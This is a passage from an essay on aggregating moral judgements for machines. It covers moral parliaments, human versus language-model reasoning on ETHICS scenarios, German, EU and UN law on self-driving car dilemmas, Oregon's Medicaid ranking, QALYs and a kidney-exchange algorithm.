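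Kuilman and colleagues counted how many of the six principles each decision respected or violated. Borda voting seemed to work well on average, but the count varied a great deal between dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about one principle. They declined to call Borda significantly better than the other rules because they thought a good average is weak evidence that a car behaves acceptably in unusual cases, and because the result depends too much on how programmers define the principles. With tens of thousands of answers, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

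The way the principles are defined does seem to decide the result. To estimate years of life, the researchers assumed that children are 10, adults 35 and elderly people 60, and that everyone lives to 85. One child then has 75 years left and two elderly people have 50 between them, so the third principle favours the child while the second favours the pair. Half of the six principles are forms of utilitarianism, and they usually agree when no animals are involved and everyone is about the same age. Splitting utilitarianism into three gives its supporters more seats. A principle that applies to few of the website's dilemmas also gets a low score, even from visitors who always follow it.

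The measure of success also favours Borda. Delegates vote according to their principles, so a rule that chooses the option most delegates support will tend to respect many principles. With only two options, Borda voting differs from a majority vote mainly in letting delegates abstain when their principle favours neither option. That is reasonable, but the experiment can't show that the decisions were morally better. Virtue ethics has no delegates, because the researchers found no good way to turn it into a formula.

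### Moving the moral weighing somewhere else

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) offers a general diagnosis of these difficulties. (This is Kevin Baum, not the Seth Baum who wrote about standing and measurement.) It distinguishes three kinds of aggregation. Value aggregation combines the morally relevant features of an option, such as lives and fairness, into an overall evaluation. Choice aggregation combines different people's preferences. Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across the situations the machine might be in and the moral theories that might be true. Expected choiceworthiness is an example of the last kind, while the Moral Machine parliament uses the public's choices to set the credences.

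The running example is a program that must decide whether to remove a news post containing "Napalm Girl", the famous photograph of a naked child in the Vietnam War. Removing the post has one point in its favour, protecting children, and one against, suppressing a historical document. Leaving it up has one point against and two in favour, because the photograph is historically important and in the public domain. The decision depends on how the program combines these points. If it allows any option with at least two favourable points, it must leave the post up. If a single unfavourable point rules an option out, it can neither remove the post nor leave it up.

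If designers can't agree on such a rule and poll the public instead, each respondent has to weigh dignity against history, and the designers still have to weigh the respondents against each other. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that combining people's views only moves the moral weighing, often to a place where it is harder to see. For example, averaging preference vectors determines how much youth counts relative to the number of lives.

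This seems right, but giving people a say can still be a good reason to move the weighing elsewhere. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject social aggregation, but they want designers to state their assumptions openly and let others challenge them. CREP meets this standard better than an average of preference vectors does, because its deliberators have to say which theories they used. However, the deliberators also do much of the weighing themselves.

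### The same verdict for different reasons

CREP counts the theories that reach the same verdict, even if their reasons differ. Utilitarians would save five people instead of one because that preserves more well-being, and contractualists would do so because anyone who might be among the six would want the better odds. But if the five ran into the road against a red light and the one was crossing legally, the two theories may disagree, and the rule of saving more people would lose the support of one of them. As Savulescu and colleagues point out, utilitarians care about responsibility only for its consequences, such as encouraging people to cross safely, while contractualists can also consider what people deserve.

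A machine can likewise match people's verdicts without sharing their reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 short scenarios from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts. Three people and seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, judged each scenario. In three of the five parts, they also chose their reasons from fixed lists, which included harm, promise-keeping, truthfulness and respect.

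Those three models matched the human majority's verdict 88.3% to 88.9% of the time. Their reasons matched much less well. When people and models could choose several principles, the researchers measured

overlap = principles both chose / principles either chose.

If one person picks harm and respect and another picks harm and truthfulness, the overlap is 1/3. The table gives the average overlap for scenarios about everyday wrongdoing and for scenarios about whether an excuse releases someone from a duty.

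| Pairs compared | Everyday wrongdoing | Duties and excuses |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.420 | 0.265 |
| Two of the three leading models | 0.687 | 0.478 |
| A person and a model | 0.350 | 0.235 |

The bottom row is more fairly compared with the top row than with 88.9%, beside which it looks alarming. People who judged the same scenarios didn't agree much about the principles either, and a model differed from a person only slightly more than another person did. Some of the disagreement is probably harmless, since one act can be both hurtful and disrespectful. More notably, the leading models closely resembled each other.

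The stronger evidence is that people and models differed systematically in how they judged excuses. In one scenario, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the other person replies that they stole the car. All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people labelled it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models labelled it morally wrong. Across these scenarios, people's most common answer was "irrelevant", at 37.9%, but the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. The models' answers seem to reflect the wrongness of the theft rather than its relevance to the toll. They also mentioned promise-keeping much less often than people's answers did.

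Machidon and colleagues drew their annotators from a pool of only five people with a similar Central European background, so the human pattern may not hold elsewhere. A model's stated reasons also may not be what caused its verdict. Even so, asking for reasons revealed a difference between Claude and Gemini that verdicts alone would have hidden. The two models matched the majority almost equally often, at 88.9% and 88.7%, but Gemini's mix of reasons was considerably further from the human one than Claude's was.

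## How does public opinion compare with the law on self-driving cars?

Carmakers have to obey the law, though they can ignore an ethical theory, so any average of people's moral judgements that guides a real car has to fit the rules of the countries where the car drives. Germany was the first country to write comprehensive rules for self-driving cars, including some for unavoidable crashes. The European Union later adopted similar rules.

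### The German ethics rules

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) advised Germany's transport minister. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. Its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, an auxiliary bishop and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Three of its twenty rules are about dilemmas.

Rule 7 gives human life priority over animals and property, so a car must accept damage to either if this prevents injury to a person. The commission admitted that this could backfire, for example if a car avoided a pedestrian by hitting a road tanker and caused an oil spill. It kept the rule because following it is technically feasible and would prevent harm in most cases.

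Rule 8 covers choices between one human life and another. The commission thought these choices depend too much on the particular situation for anyone to program an ethically unquestionable answer in advance. It relied on a distinction in German criminal law between an unlawful act and a culpable one. In 1951 the lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a runaway freight car heading for a crowded passenger train. A railway official diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel thought the official was not culpable. But a court can excuse the official afterwards without telling all railway officials to do the same, whereas a programmer has to give the instruction beforehand.

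Rule 9 has four parts:

- Cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The second and third parts are hard to reconcile because a program that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes injure one person instead of two. The commission begins its explanation with a case about a hijacked plane.

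### The 2006 judgment on hijacked planes

In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision of the Aviation Security Act that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground. Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, makes human dignity inviolable. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving reads the judgment to mean that the state may not sacrifice innocent people for other potential victims, because this would reduce them to mere instruments. Most German legal scholars conclude that the state may not offset some lives against others at all, even a few passengers against a full stadium.

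The pilot who fires on the plane knows which people will die, whereas someone programming a self-driving car does so long before a crash, when nobody knows who the victims will be. The commission thought that minimising the number of victims could respect human dignity if it reduced every road user's risk equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed.

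Equal measure is a demanding condition. Suppose that every dilemma sets one pedestrian against two walking together, and that the car is equally likely to be heading for either side. If cars always stay on course, everyone in a dilemma has a 1/2 chance of being hit. If cars always spare the pair, one of the three people is hit, so the average risk falls to 1/3. But each person's risk then equals the share of their dilemmas in which they are alone, so they are better off, as the vaccination argument requires, only if that share is below 1/2. Someone who always walks alone goes from a 1/2 chance of being hit to certainty.

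The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but it made a possible exception for cases where several lives are already in immediate danger. If a car is sliding towards four people and must hit either one or three of them, hitting one seemed reasonable to the commission. A person on the pavement is different, because the car would endanger them only by swerving. The members could not agree on all of this and asked for further research.

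### What the 2021 Act leaves open

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 turned some of these rules into law. It requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider their importance and put human life first.
- If the unavoidable harm is to one human life or another, it must not weight them by personal characteristics.

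A 2022 decree added a rule known as the "Mercedes rule" because a Mercedes representative had said that the company's cars would put their occupants first. If a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it must not give lower priority to protecting those other people.

The Act doesn't include the commission's bans on offsetting victims and on sacrificing uninvolved people. Suppose a car will kill five people if it stays on course and one other person if it swerves. Choosing at random would kill three on average. The Act doesn't expressly require or forbid any of these policies. Its general aim of reducing harm seems to favour swerving, but the usual German view of human dignity seems to rule it out. Until a court or the legislature settles the matter, manufacturers have to choose a policy themselves.

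This silence is understandable, since the commission itself was divided, but every option leaves the legislature responsible for deaths. In this example, forbidding swerving lets four more people die, while requiring swerving kills someone who would otherwise have been safe.

The European Convention on Human Rights doesn't clearly settle the question either. Article 2 protects the right to life and permits lethal force only for a few purposes, such as defending someone against unlawful violence, none of which fits a traffic dilemma. But it also obliges states to take reasonable precautions against known dangers to life, which is an argument for cars that minimise deaths.

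One relevant precedent is the European Court of Human Rights' judgment on the 2002 Moscow theatre siege. The Russian authorities released a gas that killed many of the hostages, and the Court accepted the decision to use it, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving. A pedestrian in the path of a swerving car may also have a real chance of survival. However, the gas was meant to rescue the people it endangered, whereas the pedestrian gains nothing from the swerve.

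German constitutional law is also unusually strict. Austria's constitution has no comparable general guarantee of dignity, and Austrian lawyers disagree about whether a car may be programmed to kill the smaller group. Even in Germany, Eric Hilgendorf, who chaired the commission's working group on unavoidable harm, suspects that the principle that one life weighs as much as any number of lives can hold only while such choices remain hypothetical.

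### The EU and UN rules

The European Commission (2022) set out technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The regulation requires a car to brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and to minimise risks to its occupants and other road users. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the car must not weight people by personal characteristics or give people outside the car lower priority than those inside. Its strategy for avoiding collisions or reducing their severity should also take account of how vulnerable the road users are. Like the German Act, the regulation has no clause on whether a car may hit one person to save five, so the answer depends on what "minimise risks" means.

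A United Nations forum approved global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. A UN Regulation applies to countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale, while a Global Technical Regulation also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

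Neither version automatically binds every country. UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object to the UN Regulation. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object. Each country decides through its own procedures whether to adopt all or part of the technical regulation, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety agency, NHTSA. The law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the text into its own regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

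Sidley quotes the draft's main provisions on collisions. The driving system must not cause a collision, and when it can't avoid one, it "shall aim to mitigate its severity". These provisions don't rank victims, but severity can be measured in several ways. Suppose a car can hit one person, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or three people, who would each have a 20% chance of dying and otherwise break a leg. Hitting the three would cause fewer deaths on average but hurt more people.

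| Measure of severity | Hit the one | Hit the three | Less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.9 | 0.6 | Hit the three |
| Number of people hit | 1 | 3 | Hit the one |
| Highest risk of death for any person | 90% | 20% | Hit the three |

An engineer has to choose how the car measures harm, which is a moral choice and can bring personal characteristics back into the decision. If an old pedestrian is twice as likely as a young one to die when hit at the same speed, a car that must hit one of them and minimises expected deaths will hit the young one. Most Moral Machine visitors chose the opposite, and the car may also break the EU rule if it estimates frailty from apparent age. A car that isn't allowed to use age can still slow down, which helps both pedestrians.

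Experts at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) were still drafting a guide to interpreting the rules after their seventeenth workshop, in spring 2026, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The guide could narrow down what manufacturers must do, although the rules rely more on a manufacturer's documented case for safety than on fixed tests.

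In May 2026, a representative of the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user", according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The experts noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a meeting in July. Counting a dog as a road user wouldn't by itself make it equal to a person, but a clause that protects all road users would then need a rule for which to protect first.

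### The nine preferences and the law

The table compares the nine Moral Machine preferences with the German and EU rules on unavoidable harm. "Not addressed" means that none of these rules settles the choice.

| Moral Machine preference | German ethics rules, 2017 | German Act and decree, 2021–22 | EU regulation, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People over pets | Required | Required | Not addressed |
| More lives over fewer | Permitted as general programming, but forbidden if it sacrifices uninvolved people | Not addressed | Not addressed |
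| Younger over older | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Higher over lower social status | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Fit over unfit | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Women over men | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Required only towards uninvolved people | Permitted | Permitted |
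| Staying on course over swerving | Required if swerving would sacrifice an uninvolved person | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Some of these entries are open to interpretation. The German ethics rules don't list social status among their examples of personal features, but it clearly seems to be one. Jaywalking is something a person does, so a ban on weighting people by their characteristics probably doesn't cover it. It still isn't a good reason for a car to steer towards someone, because being hit is far worse than the usual penalty, which is a fine at most.

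All three sets of rules forbid four of the public's nine preferences. But when Bigman and Gray added the option of equal treatment, majorities chose it for all four features. On gender, fitness and status, the law seems to agree with what most people want when equal treatment is an option.

Age is the most doubtful of the four, because a much smaller majority favoured ignoring it. The strongest evidence that the public disagrees with the German rules on age comes from an experiment in Germany.

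### German drivers in a virtual car

Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, compared the ethics commission's rules with the choices 189 people made while driving a car in virtual reality. The car travelled at 36 kilometres an hour, and obstacles appeared on both possible paths. Participants had four seconds to change lanes or stay where they were. The screen went black just before the collision.

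| Choice in the simulator | How often people made it | German ethics rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hit one adult rather than two, four or six | 95.4% of trials | May be justifiable |
| Save a child rather than an adult or an elderly person | About 90% | Forbidden |
| Save an adult rather than an elderly person | 72% | Forbidden |
| Drive onto the pavement and hit one person to save two | 85% | Forbidden |
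| Drive into a chasm to save two people | 52% | A car must not demand it |
| Drive into a chasm to save five, six or seven people | About 70% | A car must not demand it |

The result for children is striking because drivers in the simulator could ignore age simply by staying in their lane. The starting lane was random, so a driver who did this would save the child half the time. If a share s of drivers always saved the child and the others ignored age, then

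s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.9,

which gives s = 0.8. On this simple model, about four in five drivers took age into account. The same calculation for the Moral Machine gave only about half.

The participants were driving and had four seconds to act. They weren't writing a rule for every car in the country, so their choices don't show that four in five Germans want cars to save children first. Someone might swerve to save a child and still not want the state to rank citizens by age. Bergmann and colleagues suspect that people would be less comfortable with distinctions by age in a wider social context.

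Virtual reality probably didn't produce the result. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, compared six versions of such traffic dilemmas, which differed in how abstract they were, whether they used virtual reality and whether people had limited time. None of these differences strongly influenced people's choices. This is also useful evidence for the text surveys, which critics often dismiss as armchair exercises.

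Participants also responded to the risk of injury. Bergmann and colleagues included a kneeling man, whose head was lower and so more exposed. When participants had to choose between him and a standing man, 62% saved the kneeling man. The share who saved a child over an adult fell from 90% when the adult was standing to 79% when he was kneeling. People therefore treat age and vulnerability as partly separate. Some of the sympathy for children may come from the thought that a car will hurt them more, and the EU regulation allows a car to consider vulnerability.

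The results on pavements are the ones that most directly contradict the German commission's rule about uninvolved people. Only 2.6% of participants never drove onto the pavement. But participants weren't told why the other people were standing in the road. Bergmann and colleagues mention the case of two people who carelessly walk in front of a car, which could avoid them only by hitting someone on the pavement. It seems unfair for the bystander to be hit because the other two were careless, and a survey that made this explicit might find more support for the rule.

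The conflict over self-sacrifice is smaller than it looks. In the simulator, 39% of participants always drove into the chasm, 20% never did, 17% did so only when the group was large enough, and 24% followed no consistent pattern. Participants were choosing whether to risk their own (virtual) lives, whereas the commission objected to a programmer making that choice for the passenger. Its example is a car on a mountain road with children playing ahead. A driver may decide to go over the cliff to save them, but if the car is programmed to do so, the person who dies hasn't made that decision. People can admire the driver and still refuse to buy the car, which is roughly what Bonnefon and colleagues found in their surveys.

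About two thirds of the participants were men, the average age was 24, and nobody was in danger. Bergmann and colleagues accept that people's behaviour alone can't establish what is right. They still regard the gap as a challenge to the German rules, because norms and intuitions are not in reflective equilibrium. That seems right for the pavement rule, which its supporters should be able to explain to the 85%. But reflective equilibrium starts from considered judgements, and a decision made in four seconds is hardly one, so the intuitions may need to change rather than the rules.

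### The human-rights argument

Some critics of the Moral Machine argue that human-rights law forbids using its results to program cars, however many people agree with them. Their argument combines the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention with the ban on discrimination in Article 14. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has an equal right to life, and the law must protect it without discrimination.
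2. If every car spares the young, an old person has no chance of surviving a dilemma that sets them against a young one. Without such a program, they would have about an even chance.
3. A state that permitted the program would therefore be protecting old people's lives less because of their age.
4. A majority has no power to authorise this, because human rights exist partly to protect people from majorities.

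The argument is convincing for gender and social status, but only because choosing on those grounds is discriminatory, not because it leaves someone with no chance of being saved. A car that always saves the larger group also leaves a lone pedestrian with no chance. Being alone isn't a status like being a woman, so the argument doesn't show that counting lives is unlawful.

Age is harder to judge. A rule that favours the young would treat people who live under it all their lives alike, since they would benefit when young and lose out when old. People who are already old when it begins would only lose. The law already treats people differently by age in areas such as pensions and driving licences. Bergmann and colleagues point out that the German constitution doesn't list age among the forbidden grounds of discrimination, so the commission's ban goes further than that list. Lawyers can therefore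 reasonably disagree about age in a way they can't about gender. The omission doesn't make a preference for the young lawful, however, because the guarantee of dignity still applies.

The same critics make a second argument, from negligence law. Suppose a carmaker follows a survey in a country that prefers to spare the elderly, one of its cars kills a child, and the parents sue. The company will be liable if it failed to act as a reasonable person would, so it may want to show the court that millions of people approved of its program. That would probably not persuade a British court. In *Healthcare at Home v Common Services Agency*, the UK Supreme Court held that evidence from ordinary people about what they would have done can't establish what a reasonable person would do, because reasonableness is a legal standard that the judge applies.

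A carmaker would be in a stronger position if parliament had written the public's preference into a statute, because the company could then say it had obeyed the law. The statute might still be incompatible with the Convention. Critics also object that such a statute would leave the child's family without a remedy. A compensation fund could meet that objection, but not the complaint about discrimination.

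### The careful driver and the average driver

Even for ordinary driving, British law doesn't use the average driver as its standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles under which self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Draft principles from June 2026 describe such a driver as better than average.

The average is a poor target because a few dangerous drivers can make it much worse. Suppose nine drivers each cause one crash per million miles and a tenth, who often drives drunk, causes eleven. The mean is

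(9 × 1 + 11) / 10 = 2.

A car that causes 1.5 crashes per million miles beats this average but is more dangerous than nine of the ten drivers.

This is an average of how people drive, not of what they judge right, and the British standard doesn't say whom a car should hit. Still, neither kind of average determines the legal standard, which is about how a driver ought to drive. Many people speed, and a survey might show that most of them think it acceptable, but a car that copied them wouldn't meet the standard. Public opinion can still matter when parliament decides how much care to require, since safer driving usually means slower journeys.

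### When opinion and law conflict

Even if a survey shows that most people want cars to save children first, a carmaker in the EU can't lawfully program its cars to do so. This doesn't mean the public is mistaken. Slavery was once lawful, and its opponents were right to condemn it. A law can also be too cautious. If the German commission's ban on sacrificing uninvolved people leads to many deaths that a better rule would prevent, the people who swerved in the simulator may have judged better than the lawyers did.

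The conflict between public opinion and the law also doesn't show that the law should change. The public may have answered a badly framed question, as with gender in the Moral Machine, or may hold a prejudice that the law exists to restrain. Even if a well-designed survey found that most people favour saving children first, they would still have to answer the objection of the elderly person whom that rule puts last. But the finding would give legislators a reason to reconsider the ban on using age, particularly if most people still held that view after hearing the objection.

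Surveys can be more useful where the law doesn't settle a question. They show a fairly clear public preference for saving more lives, although support is weaker when people can choose equal treatment. The German Act and the EU regulation leave the matter open, and in the United States neither federal law nor the early state laws dealt with it. Arizona's 2021 law, for instance, requires a car to reach a "minimal risk condition" if its driving system fails, but has no rule for choosing between victims. In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission declined to prescribe solutions to such dilemmas and called for the public to help find them.

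However, a court might rule that a German carmaker violated a bystander's dignity by programming its cars to hit one bystander instead of five people in the road, even though no clause of the Act forbids this. Survey results would support the carmaker's choice, and perhaps most philosophers would too, but the company still couldn't know in advance how the court would rule. Legislators could remove much of this uncertainty by deciding the question themselves, and they would then have to defend their decision to voters and, if someone challenged it, to the constitutional court.

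## What happened when public valuations met discrimination law in health care?

Public opinion and discrimination law conflicted in health care decades before anyone had to program a self-driving car. Around 1990, Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to everyone below the poverty line, and to pay for this by no longer covering the treatments that did the least good. A state commission ranked 709 condition-treatment pairs, and the budget would have covered 587 of them. Oregon needed federal permission, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused in August 1992.

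### The Oregon formula

The commission's ranking relied partly on a telephone survey of 1,001 residents, who rated how bad it would be to live with various symptoms and limitations. The commission averaged their ratings to give each state of health a value between 0 (death) and 1 (full health). For each treatment, it also estimated how likely patients were to end up in each state. The benefit of a treatment was

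net benefit = Σ pᵢvᵢ − Σ qᵢvᵢ,

where vᵢ is the value of state i, pᵢ is its probability with treatment and qᵢ is its probability without.

Suppose two treatments each save 90% of patients who would otherwise die. One restores them to full health, and the other leaves them unable to walk, a state the public values at 0.6 on average. The net benefits are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The second treatment saves as many lives but ranks lower because its survivors are disabled.

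An early list, based partly on cost, ranked dental caps above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a potentially fatal condition. The commission then sorted treatments into broad categories, ranked them by net benefit within each category, and moved some by hand, so the survey was only one influence on the final order. Even so, Ervin objected in *Who gets to live?* that other people's perceptions of a patient's life would drive treatment decisions.

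### Why the government refused

HHS (1992) concluded that Oregon had based its list in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less, which the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 prohibits. Its main evidence was that people without a disability systematically rate life with that disability lower than people who have it do. Oregon's commission had noticed this difference in its survey.

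HHS also objected to the changes the commissioners had made by hand, because the commissioners had used "quality of life" and "ability to function" as criteria. Its third objection was that Oregon would have covered liver transplants for most patients with cirrhosis (line 366 on the list) but not for those whose cirrhosis came from alcohol (line 690). HHS saw no medical basis for the difference, and alcoholism can count as a disability. HHS suggested that Oregon could instead require evidence that a patient had enough social support for rehabilitation, as Medicare did.

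The state could still consider the cost of a procedure, or any neutral factor that didn't particularly exclude disabled people. HHS gave the example of a Supreme Court case that let a state cut the number of hospital days it covered from 20 to 14.

Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had only a limited effect on the list. HHS pointed to the state's own analysis, which replaced every value from the survey with 0.5. In that analysis, more than 120 services moved at least 30 places, more than 50 moved at least 50 places, and one moved 161. These figures show that the survey affected the list, but they don't measure its bias, because a fair survey would also change the order. A better test of bias would have replaced the public's ratings with those of people who had the conditions.

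The governor, Barbara Roberts, attacked the refusal in the *New York Times*. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reprints the reply by Louis Sullivan, the health secretary, who said that approval would have led to a lawsuit and delayed the plan for years. Critics in Oregon also pointed out that the existing system turned away sick people who couldn't pay. This is a serious objection, since many of those who would have gained coverage were presumably disabled. But Oregon could expand coverage without using the survey, and soon did.

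A harder objection is that a ranking has to give some credit for restoring people's ability to function, or there is no basis for paying for a hip replacement. HHS told Oregon to redo the list without considering function at all. Taken literally, that instruction would have hurt many disabled people by making the treatments they wanted look worthless.

### What changed before approval in March 1993

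Oregon dropped the survey and ranked treatments by how likely they were to prevent death and to leave patients without symptoms. The second criterion still favoured patients who could recover completely. According to NASHP's *Breakthrough or Barrier?*, a Justice Department opinion in January 1993 led to a request for further changes, and Oregon then had to remove the symptom criterion. The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993 but still cited concerns about the disability law. Education Week's *State News Roundup* (1993) reports that 71 disability and other advocacy groups had written to President Clinton to oppose the plan.

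Even a ranking that ignores quality of life can disadvantage disabled patients, because a disability can lower the chance of surviving an operation. Peters considers whether ranking patients by survival rates might also violate disabled people's rights. But a survival rate is a fact about the treatment that doctors can check, whereas the survey recorded strangers' opinions of the patient's life.

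### Quality-adjusted life years

Oregon's formula was an early relative of the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which health economists use to compare treatments:

QALYs = years of life × value of the state of health.

The values usually come from surveys of the general public. In a common method, people say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given health state. If the average answer is six years, the state has a value of 0.6. That average could come from general agreement or from half the respondents saying three years and half saying nine.

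Suppose a drug costs $200,000 and gives patients ten more years of life. It produces 10 QALYs for a patient who is otherwise healthy, at $20,000 each. It produces only 6 QALYs for a patient who already has a disability valued at 0.6, at about $33,000 each. An insurer that pays up to $30,000 per QALY would cover the drug for the first patient and refuse it to the second. In practice, insurers and governments assess treatments rather than individuals, so the people most at risk of being refused are those whose illness causes the disability.

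Asking disabled people instead of the public solves only part of the problem, because it lowers the calculated benefit of curing a disability. If they value their state at 0.9, the drug produces 9 QALYs for them, almost as many as for anyone else. But a cure would then add only 0.1 per year instead of 0.4, or 1 QALY over ten years instead of 4. CREP left the preference for sparing people without disabilities unsettled pending better data on disability and well-being, and those data will depend heavily on whom researchers ask.

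One alternative, called "equal value of life years gained", gives every added year of life the same value, whatever the patient's health, and still uses the public's ratings to value improvements in health. The life-extending drug then counts for 10 in both groups, and the cure still counts for 4. A policy brief by the National Council on Disability, a federal agency, lists this method among several others, including one called "health years in total". The weakness of the equal-value method is that it gives ten extra years in severe pain the same value as ten in good health.

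### NICE and the American rules

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on what to pay for, still uses QALYs as its standard measure. Patients describe their health, and a sample of the British public supplies the values for those descriptions. NICE generally counts a QALY the same whoever gains it, but since 2022 it has given extra weight, up to 1.7 times the normal weight, to treatments for the most severe conditions. One of its two tests of severity is how many QALYs in total a patient stands to lose, which somewhat favours the young.

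NICE's 2008 guidelines on social value judgements allowed it to restrict a treatment by age when age was a good guide to benefits or risks, but not on the grounds that younger people mattered more. NICE treated other personal features, such as sex and ethnicity, in much the same way. It took its position on age from its Citizens Council, a panel of 30 members of the public who heard from experts and debated the question. The council also rejected giving people priority for their social roles at different ages, such as raising children. Older patients can still lose out, because a life-saving treatment produces fewer QALYs for someone with fewer years left.

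American law is stricter about disability. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act forbids disability discrimination by programmes that receive federal money. HHS updated its regulations under that law in *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (Federal Register, 2024). A new section, *Value assessment methods* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), forbids these programmes to use any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny people treatment or an equal opportunity to receive it. This rules out the calculation with the $200,000 drug, but not every use of QALYs. For example, an insurer could still use the public's ratings to compare two pain treatments if neither affects how long patients live.

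The rule on value assessment remains in force in December 2026, although other parts of the 2024 regulations have changed. In September a federal judge struck out the requirements on serving disabled people in the community, but the disability organisation AAPD (2026) notes that the ruling affects only certain parts of the regulations. Another disability organisation, DREDF (2026), reports that HHS issued a rule on 30 October excluding most gender dysphoria from its definition of disability. Neither change affects how programmes may value a year of life.

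Other American laws restrict QALYs in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled people. The Affordable Care Act forbids the government to use them as a threshold for coverage or payment. Lakdawalla and Doctor (2024), in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*, add that the Inflation Reduction Act bars standard QALYs when Medicare sets maximum drug prices. In March 2026, the patient advocacy group PIPC (2026) argued that GLOBE, a proposed Medicare pricing model, would violate the Affordable Care Act's ban. The model would draw on prices in other countries, some of which use QALYs when negotiating with drug companies.

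QALYs also became an issue in Oregon again. The NCD (2022) complained that federal officials no longer checked whether state Medicaid programmes used them, and chose Oregon as a case study. Oregon's legislature then passed its own ban, which took effect in January 2025. Gingerich (2024), in *Changes to HERC statute*, explains that the state's commission may still consider patients' own reports of their quality of life. The ranked list is ending too. The Oregon Health Authority (2026) says that from 1 January 2027 the state may not refuse coverage because of a treatment's position on the list. The change is happening because Oregon's exemption from Medicaid's ordinary coverage rules is running out, not because of a new finding of discrimination.

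### Public weights in a kidney exchange

A kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. Two patients can swap donors if each patient's donor is compatible with the other patient. Finding the best set of swaps in a large pool is too hard to do by hand, so exchanges use algorithms. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tested how the public's judgements could guide such an algorithm.

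The researchers first asked 100 people online to name four attributes that a kidney policy should consider and four that it should not. Age was the most popular answer, with 80 people saying the policy should consider it and 10 saying it should not, although the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Health-related behaviour such as drinking came second (53 to 5), and general health third (44 to 9). Far fewer people mentioned dependents (18 to 5) or a criminal record (9 to 4), and they kept only the top three attributes.

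Another 289 people then compared eight fictional patients in all 28 possible pairs. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, like those chatbot developers use, and gave the most popular patient a score of 1. When two patients are compared, one with double the other's score is twice as likely to be chosen.

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
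| 30 | 1 a month | Healthy | 94% | 1 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

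They also fitted a simpler model with one weight per attribute. In this model, being 70 multiplies a patient's score by about 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and cancer by 0.29. (The published table seems to list six of the model's scores against the wrong patients, because they multiply correctly only if neighbouring entries change places.)

The algorithm uses the public's scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney that day, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach that number. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap with either of the others, so the one with the lower score misses out.

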